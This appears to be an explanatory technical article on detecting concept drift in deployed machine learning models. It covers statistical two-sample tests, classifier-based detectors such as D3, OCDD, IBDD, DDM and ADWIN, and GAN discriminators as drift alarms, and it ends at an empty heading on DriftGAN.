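# Concept drift detection in deployed machine learning systems, with generative adversarial networks and density-based clustering

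## What drift is and why deployed models are monitored for it

Drift detection means checking whether the data a deployed machine learning model receives still resemble its training data. A model learns a rule from past examples, and that rule stays fixed until someone retrains the model, even as the conditions that produce the data change. When the data no longer fit the rule, the model keeps returning predictions in the same format and at the same speed, but more of them are wrong. A drift detector is a program that compares a recent batch of data with an older one and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

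For example, Suprem, Arulraj and colleagues (2020), in *ODIN*, trained several object detectors, networks that find and label things such as cars and traffic lights, on different parts of a collection of 100,000 dashboard-camera images. One network, trained mostly on clear daytime scenes, had a mean average precision of 0.416 on images from clear days and 0.208 on images from snowy weather. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the objects and labelling them correctly. A network of the same design, trained on the same number of mostly snowy images, scored 0.335 on the snowy test images, so they were not simply too hard. Snow may not account for the whole drop, because the snowy test set seems to include night scenes, and the clear-day network scored only 0.079 on night images. That network's training images also included a few snowy ones.

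### Input shift, label shift and real drift

Write X for an input and Y for its label, the correct answer that the model should predict. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of input and label, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

Drift is any change over time in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This distribution is the product of P(X), how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X), how likely each label is for a given input. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of more than 130 publications, and identify three sources of drift: P(X) changes alone, P(Y|X) changes alone, or both change together, which they say happens in many real applications.

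*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, an article on machine learning in radiology, gives a hospital example of each kind of change. Input shift is a change in P(X). If the average age of the patients rises, the model receives a larger share of scans from older people. It may then get worse because its training set held few such scans, even though the relation between scan and diagnosis can stay the same. Snow on the road is also input shift, since a car under snow is still a car. Suprem and colleagues describe this kind of drift as occurring in the model and not in reality, but snow is a real change in the model's surroundings.

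Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the labels, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. For example, a hospital might revise its diagnostic protocol so that a shadow once labeled harmless is now labeled as disease, even if the scans look the same.

Label shift does not fit neatly into the formula above. Suppose that 80% of people with some illness cough, 10% of healthy people do, and these rates never change. When 1% of the population is ill, 10.7% of people cough, and about 7% of the coughers are ill. If the illness spreads to 10% of the population, 17% of people cough, and 47% of the coughers are ill. The change in the frequency of the illness alone has changed both the inputs (who coughs) and the meaning of an input (what a cough implies). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*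 (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) accordingly lists a change in P(Y) among the possible causes of real drift.

The names are a trap for anyone who reads more than one paper. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for every change in P(X,Y). The radiology article keeps the same words for real drift alone. Some authors divide the vocabulary by speed instead and call a sudden change "concept shift" and only a slow one "concept drift", as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, point out. The commonest synonyms are these:

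| Term | What changes | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | P(X,Y) | concept drift (broad sense), dataset shift |
| Input shift | P(X) | covariate shift, virtual drift, data drift, domain drift |
| Label shift | P(Y) | prior probability shift |
| Real drift | P(Y\|X) | concept drift (narrow sense), actual drift, task drift |

Several of the names for input shift carry an extra condition, that P(Y|X) stays fixed. In practice nobody can confirm that condition without labels.

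### Patterns over time

Drift also varies in how it unfolds. In abrupt drift one distribution replaces another at a single moment, as when a machine fails or a pandemic changes what people buy. In incremental drift the distribution moves through intermediate states, as when a sensor loses a little sensitivity every month. Gradual drift involves only the old and new distributions, and each item comes from one or the other, with the new one becoming steadily more likely. When a firm replaces its cameras one at a time, for example, each picture comes from either an old camera or a new one. In recurring drift an earlier distribution returns, as holiday shopping patterns do each year.

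Authors do not distinguish incremental from gradual drift very reliably. Khan and Sadaoui define gradual drift as a mixture of old and new, but their example, machinery that wears out slowly, fits incremental drift better. Webb and colleagues, in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), show several curves that earlier definitions of gradual drift can neither include nor rule out, and call the field's terminology "non-uniform and inconsistently applied".

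How an operator should respond to an alarm depends on the pattern of drift. Retraining the whole model suits a permanent change but can be a mistake when the old conditions are about to return. *Legilimens* (2025), a paper on video analysis for small devices, reports a test with 50 artificial videos stitched from 30-second segments, in which a sunny highway changed to a snowy city street and then back. Every method lost accuracy when the snow arrived, because none had been exposed to such scenes. The method that retrained the whole model on the snow then also did badly when the highway returned, although it had handled the highway well before. Slower or more cautious updates preserved more of the earlier accuracy.

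### The 2022 study of ageing models

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, report that models lost accuracy as they aged in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset they tested. They used four standard regression models and 32 datasets covering weather in Basel, hospital waiting times, flight delays at 15 airports, and the prices of 11 shares. For each pair, they simulated deployment at many random dates. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data, tested it on data from some number of days later, and divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training. A ratio above 1 means that the error has grown.

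We can infer little from the 91% about how bad the degradation was, because Vela and colleagues state no numeric cut-off for counting a pair as degraded. They considered both the size of the ratio and its spread, since some models stayed accurate on average while their worst cases got worse. The paper does use a limit of double the original error in a separate analysis of how long models remain accurate. Also, 26 of the 32 datasets concern flights or share prices, so they don't represent deployed models in general.

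They also argue that ageing is distinct from drift, partly on the grounds that they had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to predict. This is not very convincing, since the exclusion does not rule out slow drift, and the average error of a fixed model can hardly keep rising for months if P(X,Y) does not change. Their other observation is more useful. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after performing well for a year while a penalised linear regression stayed accurate throughout, so the damage from drift can depend on the model.

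### Why monitors often work without labels

The most direct way to detect a failing model is to measure its error, and Vela and colleagues recommend doing so as often as possible. Detectors that measure error are the largest group in Lu and colleagues' review. One of the best known, the Drift Detection Method, keeps a running error rate for the deployed model. When the rate rises past a warning level, the system starts training a replacement, and when it rises past a higher level, the system switches to the new model. Measuring error this way requires the true label of each item soon after the prediction.

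The correct label for a deployed model's input is often unavailable. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines label latency as the time between the arrival of an input and the arrival of its label, and distinguishes immediate, delayed and infinite latency. Experiments on data streams usually assume immediate latency. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists ordinary cases where this assumption fails: a bank confirms a fraud only after a dispute resolves, a clinic confirms a diagnosis after laboratory results, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan.

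Software testing has some of the longest waits for labels. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites a finding by Cabral, Minku and colleagues that developers found defects from one day to more than 11 years after the software change, though the medians were mostly around 90 days or less. The usual workaround is to wait a set time and then label the change clean if nobody has found a defect, so some defective changes are wrongly labelled clean.

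Some labels never arrive. A lender who rejects an applicant will not find out whether that person would have repaid. The error rate can therefore be measured only on approved loans, which are a selected group, and waiting longer will not correct the resulting bias. A purely random delay does less harm because it makes the estimate out of date but not systematically too high or too low.

A drift detector can make a classifier perform worse when true labels arrive late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports a simulation with AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps, in which a malware classifier received each app's true label a number of days late. Adding a drift detector improved the detection rate a lot when there was no delay, but when labels were late, classifiers with a detector such as ADWIN caught less malware than classifiers without one. ADWIN compares the average error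 in the older and newer parts of a window. By the time the detector signaled drift, the classifier was learning a pattern that was already out of date.

These are the reasons to monitor inputs, which are available immediately and cost nothing to collect. However, monitoring inputs alone cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged, as *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) and others note.

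### The four stages of a detector

Lu and colleagues divide a drift detector into four stages, and Hinder and colleagues use the same scheme with small changes. A monitor that tracks the ages of a hospital's patients can illustrate the four stages.

The detector first selects two batches of data, an older reference window that represents normal conditions and a newer test window to be checked for drift. The reference window might hold last year's patients and the test window last week's. A reference window can stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide forward behind the test window. The choice of windows has a large effect on the result. Gower-Winter and colleagues give the example of a measurement whose average climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over a hundred time steps. If the detector splits that period in the middle, as detectors commonly do, the first half averages about 2.5 and the second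 about 7.5. It then compares two distributions whose averages are 5 apart, although the measurement's average rose by 10. Small windows react quickly, while larger ones give steadier estimates and suit slow changes.

Next, the detector summarises each window. For ages, it can record the share of patients in each ten-year band. Counting in bands is impractical for images, because the number of bands grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a colour photograph has hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Hinder and colleagues survey alternatives, including records of which points are neighbours and trained models that store a compressed version of the data.

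The third stage reduces the two descriptions to one number, the dissimilarity. If the only change is that the share of patients over 70 has risen from 20% to 30%, the dissimilarity might be 10 percentage points. Lu and colleagues consider this stage the hardest part of detection, and they consider how best to measure dissimilarity an open question.

Finally, the detector decides whether to raise an alarm. Even two samples from the same hospital in the same month will differ a little, so the measured difference has to be compared with what chance alone would produce, usually through a statistical test. Hinder and colleagues call this stage normalisation because it outputs a score on a common scale, such as a probability.

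A drift detector can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. Hinder and colleagues argue that a designer should set a limit on false alarms and accept some misses, because a small enough change will always require more data than the monitor has collected, and very mild drifts tend to do less damage. A detector's false alarm rate is how often it signals when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the time, or number of samples, between a real change and the alarm. A stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate but usually lengthens the detection delay.

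### Where GANs and density-based clustering fit

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and density-based clustering serve different purposes in this scheme, but both commonly start from an encoder when the inputs are images. An encoder is a neural network that reduces a large input to a much shorter list of numbers. These numbers give the input's position in a latent space. ODIN's encoder reduces a picture of about 921,000 pixels to 1,024 numbers. During training, a second network, the decoder, has to rebuild the picture from those numbers alone, which forces the encoder to keep the important information.

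A GAN is a pair of networks with opposed goals. The generator makes artificial images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training rewards the generator each time the discriminator mistakes an artificial image for a real one.

A GAN in a drift detector both describes the reference data and measures how much new data differ from them. Its weights hold a compressed representation of the reference data, so the system need not store the old images for comparison. Hinder and colleagues describe the same approach for autoencoders, encoder-decoder pairs in which a rise in the average reconstruction error indicates drift. With a GAN, the measure can be the discriminator's score for a new input or the distance between inputs in a latent space learned through adversarial training. The detector also needs a threshold or a test to decide when that measure should trigger an alarm.

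Density-based clustering finds clusters, or groups of points that lie close together, and treats isolated points as noise. Here, the crowded regions describe normal data, and the drift alarm depends on whether new clusters form outside them. A single picture of snow remains noise, but when enough snowy pictures collect in the same part of the latent space, they form a new cluster, which signals drift.

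## Comparing old and new data with statistical tests and classifiers

GANs and clustering systems take a lot of work to build and tune, so they are worth using only if they catch changes that simpler detectors miss, or if they raise fewer false alarms. The simpler detectors compare two windows of data with a standard statistical test, or train a simple classifier to tell the windows apart. If labels arrive quickly, a detector can also track the model's error rate.

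### Fixed, sliding and adaptive windows

*STUDD* (2021) describes both fixed and sliding reference windows. The choice between them matters most for slow drift. Suppose a sensor's average reading rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day. With a one-week sliding reference window, each week's average differs from the previous week's by only 0.07 standard deviations, which is easy to mistake for noise. With a fixed window from the first week of the year, the difference reaches about 3.6 standard deviations by the last week.

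After a permanent but harmless change, a fixed reference window produces an alarm at every check until someone replaces the reference data. A window drawn from summer data will also produce alarms every winter.

Window size also affects detection. Suppose a sudden change began 100 items ago. Only a tenth of a 1,000-item test window is new data, so the window's average shifts by a tenth of the change. The average of a 100-item window reflects the full change but is about three times as noisy. The small window works better just after the change, but the large one is better once it has filled with new data, especially if the change is slight.

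ADWIN (adaptive windowing) uses a window that grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they drift, as *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) explains. No scheme can guarantee that the boundary between old and new data falls where the change happened, which is one reason Gower-Winter and colleagues call drift detection ill-posed.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

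The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares a single numerical feature across two windows. For every value x, it takes the share of items in each window that are at or below x. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 50% of last year's patients were 60 or younger and 65% of last week's patients are, then D is at least 0.15. The test works for any continuous distribution, so nobody has to assume that ages follow a bell curve. When both windows come from the same distribution, D exceeds the following threshold about 5% of the time, where n and m are the numbers of items in the two windows:

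D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (nm))

For two windows of 100 items, the threshold is about 0.19, so a D of 0.15 would not raise an alarm. For two windows of 100,000 items, it is about 0.006. At that size, a rise in the share of patients aged 60 or younger from 50% to 50.7% is statistically significant, though few models would get measurably worse because of it. The two distributions probably do differ in such a case, but the test doesn't measure whether the difference matters. A simple remedy is to require a minimum D, such as 0.1, as well as statistical significance.

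The constant 1.36 is √(−½ ln(α/2)) with the significance level α set to 0.05. Khan and Sadaoui give a different formula, √(−ln(α)/n), for KSWIN, a detector that runs this test on two windows of n items each. With α at 0.05 and n at 100, this formula gives a threshold of 0.17. That threshold is for gaps in one direction only, so a detector that uses it to count gaps in both directions will raise about twice as many false alarms as intended.

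All these thresholds assume that the items in a window are independent. Readings taken from the same machine a second apart are not independent, and a hundred of them may carry no more information than ten that are. The real false alarm rate is then higher than the nominal 5%.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A monitor usually runs many tests. With 50 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

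1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Souza, Parmezan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient unsupervised drift detector for fast and high-dimensional data streams*, cite this weakness of testing each feature separately, since one feature is enough to signal drift. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) likewise calls unsupervised detectors unreliable because they raise many false alarms, which it attributes to their ignoring the deployed classifier. They give a change in a feature that the model hardly uses as much weight as a change in its most important one.

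Repeating a test over time has the same effect. One test a day at the 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05 ≈ 18). For this reason, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) count false alarms per unit of time in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. An operator can more easily judge whether 18 false alarms a year are tolerable than whether a 5% rate is.

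The usual correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 features, 0.05 becomes 0.001, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls back to about 5%. That still leaves about 18 false alarms a year if the tests run daily, so the correction has to cover the days as well as the features. Stricter levels also raise the threshold for D:

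| Significance level of each test | Expected false alarms a year (50 features, tested daily) | Threshold for D (two windows of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 910 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | about 18 | 0.28 |
| 0.000055 | about 1 | 0.32 |

With a stricter significance level, the monitor misses more real changes. A real shift with a D of 0.23 would probably trigger an alarm at the 5% level, but probably not at the two stricter levels. Detecting the same D takes about twice as much data at the 0.001 level as at the 5% level, and nearly three times as much at the strictest level.

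Another remedy is to have the tests vote. Souza and colleagues describe a system by Korycki and Krawczyk that tests subsets of the features and signals drift only if most of the tests in a subset agree. This prevents one noisy feature from setting off the alarm, but it also means the system misses a single broken sensor. A detector can also wait for several alarms in a row, though this delays detection. Some sequential tests limit the total chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life, and an operator can apply them to the model's risk.

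### Maximum mean discrepancy

Tests on separate features miss any change in how the features relate to one another. Suppose a database error at a clinic pairs each patient's height with another patient's weight. The distributions of height and weight stay the same, so no test of either one alone can detect the error.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole items. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two items are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The statistic is

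MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each window and 0.5 between the windows, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both windows come from the same distribution, the average similarity between them is about the same as within each one, so MMD² is close to 0.

A permutation test can set the alarm threshold. The detector pools the two windows, divides the items at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes MMD² again. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the values from the shuffles.

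The full calculation compares every pair of items, about two million pairs for two windows of 1,000 items each. A faster version uses only a small fraction of the pairs, but it can lose much of the test's power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, tried both versions on research papers from different fields. The full version distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in 91% of trials, compared with 26% for the faster one.

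They also object that someone has to choose the data representation in advance, and that the resulting number is hard to interpret. The choice of σ matters too. If σ is very small, every item resembles only itself, and if it is very large, all items look alike. In both cases, the difference between the windows disappears.

### The classifier two-sample test

A classifier can learn the relevant differences from the data. If it can tell new items from old ones better than chance, the two windows have different distributions. Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out the test in five steps:

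1. Label every old item 0 and every new item 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels 0 and 1.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Signal a difference if the accuracy is higher than chance can explain.

The labels 0 and 1 record only when an item arrived, so the test does not need the true labels for the deployed model's task.

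If the old and new data have the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart does no better than chance. Its accuracy is approximately normally distributed with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of held-out items. With 400 held-out items, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, and accuracy above about 54.1% is significant at the 5% level.

When the windows do differ, the power depends on how well the classifier can separate them. If its expected accuracy is ½ + ε, the power is approximately

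Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% test. If a subtle shift allows the classifier to reach 55% accuracy, the test detects the shift 26% of the time with 100 held-out items, 64% with 400, and 99% with 1,600.

The held-out set is essential because a flexible classifier can memorise which window each training item came from, and then seem to separate windows that came from the same distribution. But holding data back leaves less for training, and a poorly trained classifier has a smaller ε. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the test unsuitable for small datasets for this reason. It also notes that accuracy is a coarse statistic, because each held-out item counts only as right or wrong. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the classifier's estimated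 probabilities instead, so a 99% confident answer counts for more than a 51% confident one. They argue that this approximates a likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful kind when both distributions are known, and that it loses no information with enough data.

In the experiments by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units did about as well as the best kernel method. It detected a difference between Bayesian and deep-learning papers in every trial, and wrongly reported one in 0.2% of trials when both samples came from the same field. Classifier accuracy is also easier to interpret than MMD². An accuracy of 70% means the classifier assigned 70% of items to the correct window, and the items it classified most confidently indicate where the windows differ.

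A classifier two-sample test compares old data with new data directly. The classifier trains on the new batch itself, so it can learn whatever distinguishes that batch, including differences that nobody anticipated. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that GAN training implicitly performs the same kind of test, but the discriminator compares real data with generated data.

A classifier trained to tell old data from new can detect differences that don't affect the deployed model's accuracy. If the inputs include a record number that rises with time, the classifier will separate any two windows perfectly and raise an alarm whether or not accuracy has changed. A software update that changes how images are compressed could have the same effect. The operator has to remove such features or check what the classifier used before acting on the alarm.

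### D3, a classifier test for streams

In *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier*, Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into the Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) for data streams. By default, D3 holds the latest 110 items, labels the oldest 100 as old and the other 10 as new, and trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the features, to separate them.

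D3 scores its classifier by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) because accuracy would be misleading. With ten times as many old items as new ones, a classifier that labelled every item "old" would be 91% accurate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen new item gets a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

D3 signals drift when the AUC reaches 0.70. It then discards the 100 oldest items and waits for the window to fill again. If the AUC is lower, it discards only the 10 oldest items and checks again after 10 more have arrived.

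D3's published pseudocode trains the classifier and computes the AUC on the same items. In low dimensions this inflates the AUC somewhat. With hundreds of features it could make the detector useless, because a weighted sum of 499 features can separate almost any 10 items from any 100 others, even if nothing has changed. Anyone who implements D3 from the pseudocode should instead score the classifier on items held out from training, for example by cross-validation, in which each part of the data is held out in turn.

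Even then, the AUC is noisy because there are only ten new items. When nothing has changed, the AUC for 10 new and 100 old items has a standard deviation of about 0.096, so it reaches 0.70 in about 2% of checks. D3 checks every 10 items, so a stable stream of 100,000 independent items would produce well over a hundred false alarms.

Gözüaçık and colleagues tested D3 on eight datasets, resetting and retraining a stream classifier after each alarm. They compared its accuracy with that of the same classifier paired with three detectors that monitor errors. D3 gave the highest accuracy on all four real datasets, with 86.7% on electricity prices against 81.3% for ADWIN, the runner-up. ADWIN was most accurate on three of the four artificial datasets. D3's overall advantage over ADWIN was not statistically significant, and its default settings were those that had worked best on these same eight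 datasets.

The measure is also indirect, because a detector with many false alarms causes frequent retraining, which helps on some streams whether or not the data have drifted. Later benchmarks that rank D3 highly have the same problem.

Like any monitor of inputs alone, D3 misses real drift that leaves P(X) unchanged. Gözüaçık and colleagues acknowledge this and add that D3 raises unnecessary alarms when P(X) changes without affecting the relation between inputs and labels. With logistic regression as its classifier, D3 also detects only differences that a weighted sum of the inputs can express. If the old data form a ring and the new data fill its centre, it will miss the change. A decision tree or a neural network could detect it but would need more data.

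### OCDD and IBDD

Two later detectors avoid training a new classifier at every check. *Concept learning using one-class classifiers for implicit drift detection* (Gözüaçık and Can, 2020) introduces the One-Class Drift Detector (OCDD), which learns from old data alone. It uses a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around its training data. New items that fall outside the boundary count as outliers. By default, OCDD examines the last 250 items and signals drift when more than 30% of them are outliers. It then retrains the model on the newest 75. Because the boundary can curve, OCDD can detect changes that D3 misses.

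*DriftGAN* (Fellicious, Julka and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a GAN-based detector, calls OCDD the best-performing unsupervised method of its time. OCDD's own evaluation supports this only in part. OCDD had the best average rank for accuracy against 17 other detectors on 13 datasets, but it was significantly better than only three of them. It is also sensitive to its settings. On one artificial dataset, accuracy was 97% with the default settings and 25% with a window of 100 and a threshold of 10%.

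Gözüaçık and Can also report using the default settings of the one-class model in the scikit-learn library, which place about half of the training data outside the boundary. If they kept those settings, ordinary data would have exceeded the 30% limit almost every time the window filled, and OCDD would in effect have retrained the classifier on a schedule.

OCDD can also miss changes that two-sample tests can detect. Suppose a hospital that treated patients of all ages starts to treat only those between 40 and 50. All the new patients fall inside the old boundary, so the number of outliers does not rise. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on age, or a sufficiently flexible classifier, would easily detect the change.

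Souza and colleagues designed the Image-Based Drift Detector (IBDD) to run quickly on data with many features. It turns each window into a grey-scale picture in which every row is a feature and every column is an item, and computes the mean squared difference between the pixels of the reference and current pictures. Its limits are the mean difference between the reference picture and 20 shuffled versions of it, plus or minus two standard deviations. It signals drift when several values in a row fall outside these limits.

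The lower limit may seem odd, since a small difference ought to mean that nothing has changed. But the columns of the two pictures hold unrelated items, so the expected squared difference for a feature, before any rescaling, is

(μ_old − μ_new)² + σ²_old + σ²_new

where μ is the feature's mean and σ² its variance. A fall in variance therefore lowers the difference. The formula also implies that IBDD is poor at detecting changes that leave every feature's mean and variance as they were, such as the mismatched heights and weights.

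In exchange, IBDD is fast. Souza and colleagues found its running time competitive with that of feature-by-feature tests once the data had about 25 features, and they recommend it for more than 100. In one test, each item was the outline of a person doing yoga, described by 426 numbers, and the outlines were flipped left to right partway through. A classifier that never retrained averaged 56% accuracy. A classifier using IBDD reached 80% after six updates, compared with 78% for one that retrained after each of the 3,000 items.

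### DDM and ADWIN, which watch the error rate

When true labels arrive soon after the predictions, a detector can monitor the model's errors and ignore input shifts that do no damage. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) treats the error rate as a factory treats its rate of defects, with limits based on the variation that chance alone would produce. Khan and Sadaoui give the limits for RDDM, a refinement of DDM. If p is the current error rate, s its standard deviation, and p_min and s_min their values when the error rate was lowest, then

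- warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

For example, if a model's error rate is at its lowest, 10%, after 900 items, s_min is 0.01, so the warning comes when p + s reaches 0.12 and the alarm when it reaches 0.13. If the error rate for new items then jumps to 30%, p + s reaches the alarm level after about 100 more items. After 10,000 stable items, the same jump would take about 300 items to detect, because the long history dilutes the new errors. RDDM discards old items to reduce this delay.

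ADWIN signals drift, and drops the older data, when the average errors in the older and newer parts of its window differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4|W|/δ) / 2m )

In this formula, |W| is the length of the window, δ limits the chance of a false alarm, and m is n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of items in the two parts. Khan and Sadaoui call m the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but the harmonic mean is twice m. With 500 items in each part and δ at 0.05, ε is about 0.15, so an error rate of 10% in the older part would have to reach about 25% in the newer part. The threshold is this high because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution of values within a fixed range, and because it allows for the many places where ADWIN may split the window.

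As Cerqueira and colleagues note, ADWIN detects a change in the mean of a distribution, so without labels it can track a single feature or the model's average confidence instead of errors. Used this way, it is another input monitor, and its alarms no longer show directly that the model is making more mistakes.

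## Using a GAN's discriminator as a drift alarm

D3 and the classifier two-sample test need a batch of new data before they can train a classifier. The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) is also a classifier, but it trains only on the reference data and artificial data from the generator. An operator can therefore train it before deployment and score each new input on arrival. Whether that score responds to drift depends on what the discriminator learns in training, which the mathematics of GANs makes fairly clear.

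### The GAN objective and the optimal discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a game between two networks. The generator G turns random noise z into an artificial item G(z). The discriminator D gives each item x a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

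V(D, G) = mean over real x of log D(x) + mean over noise z of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The first term is highest when real items score 1, and the second is highest when generated items score 0. Training alternates between the two networks. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once on a small random batch, then the generator once, and repeated this many times.

To find the best possible discriminator, hold the generator fixed. Write p_data(x) for the density of real data at x and p_gen(x) for the density of generated data. Then

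V = ∫ [ p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) ] dx

D can take a different value at every x, so we can maximise the expression in brackets separately for each one. With a = p_data(x), b = p_gen(x) and y = D(x), the task is to maximise a log y + b log(1 − y). The derivative is a/y − b/(1 − y), which equals zero when a(1 − y) = by, or y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

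If 30% of real patients but only 10% of generated patients are over 70, a discriminator that uses only this age split should give a patient over 70 a score of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 + 2 JSD, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated data. This divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap. The generator lowers V by making its data more like the real data. When p_gen equals p_data, the optimal score is ½ for every input.

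*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes D*, the optimal discriminator, as the Bayes classifier for a two-sample test, the best possible classifier for telling two samples apart. Neither sample contains new data from the deployed system.

### Inputs outside the training data

Suppose a hospital that treated only adults starts to admit children, and neither the reference data nor the generated data include any. For a child, both densities are 0, so the formula for the optimal discriminator gives 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator does not need to be defined where both densities are 0. A trained network will still output a number for a child, but the training objective does not determine whether that number is high or low.

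A classifier trained on old against new data does not have this problem. Its optimal score has the same form, p_old(x) / (p_old(x) + p_new(x)), but is now defined wherever new data occur. If children make up 20% of new patients and none of the old ones, their score is 0/0.20 = 0, and the classifier separates them perfectly from the old patients.

The alarm can miss drift among familiar inputs. In the example above, the optimal score is 0.75 for patients over 70 and about 0.44 for everyone else, so the average on the reference data is 0.53. If the over-70s grow from 30% to half of all patients, the average rises to 0.59. The discriminator then rates the drifted data as more real than the reference data, so an alarm that responds to low scores will miss the change. If the generator had instead made too many patients over 70, say 50%, the same drift would have lowered the average from 0.52 to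 0.48. With a perfect generator, the average would not change.

A discriminator is a reliable drift alarm only if the generator's fakes resemble the data that arrives after drift. Standard training doesn't encourage this, because it pushes the fakes towards the reference data.

### Evidence from anomaly detection

Anomaly detection, the search for single unusual items, provides some of the clearest evidence on how discriminators respond to unfamiliar inputs. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) describes a common criticism that a discriminator learns to recognise only what its generator makes and may fail to detect the anomalies that matter.

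*GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) makes a more optimistic case for using the discriminator to detect anomalies. A GAN trains on a finite set of items, and its generator produces many failures, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves. The paper argues that the discriminator learns to give these failures low scores and therefore gives real anomalies low scores too. It reports that in practice, a discriminator at the end of training gives high scores to training items and low scores to items far from them.

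How well a discriminator detects unfamiliar data seems to depend heavily on when training stops. In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) trained GANs on some classes of image and checked whether the discriminator gave lower scores to images of other classes, for example by training on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and testing on 6 to 9. Neither the final discriminator nor the version with the lowest training error worked, because by then the generator's images were too close to the real ones.

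They then saved versions of the discriminator throughout training and chose the one that best separated normal images from a set of real outliers. Selected this way and given features from an existing classifier, the discriminator did better than every other method they compared on all four datasets. Its AUC was 0.999 for the digits and 0.907 for TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. A simple method that measures the distance to the nearest training item reached 0.981 and 0.692 on the same features. When the GAN used raw pixels instead, its AUC on TinyImageNet fell to 0.795.

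An operator who follows this method needs some examples of abnormal inputs before deployment. Kong and Ramanan found that the outliers used to select the discriminator could differ from those in the test, which makes this requirement easier to meet. But their experiments tested unfamiliar kinds of objects, which are a large change, and do not establish that the same discriminator would respond to a camera that slowly loses focus.

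### Mode collapse

GAN training can also fail through mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of item in the data. Training rewards any output that fools the discriminator, so the generator can keep producing one kind that works. Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, demonstrated this on 100,000 points in seven clusters arranged around a circle. Their generator ended up producing points near only one cluster. They also found it hard to judge from the loss curve whether training had converged.

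Haloui and colleagues warn that a detector may treat the missing clusters as anomalies and raise false alarms. This applies to detectors like theirs, which use the generator to rebuild each input and measure the error. For a detector that uses the discriminator's score, the formula for D* implies that false alarms would instead come from ordinary inputs that the generator imitates well. If the seven clusters are equally common and the generator copies one of them perfectly, the optimal score is 1 in the six missing clusters and (1/7)/(1/7 + 1) = 1/8 in the copied one.

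### How DriftGAN works

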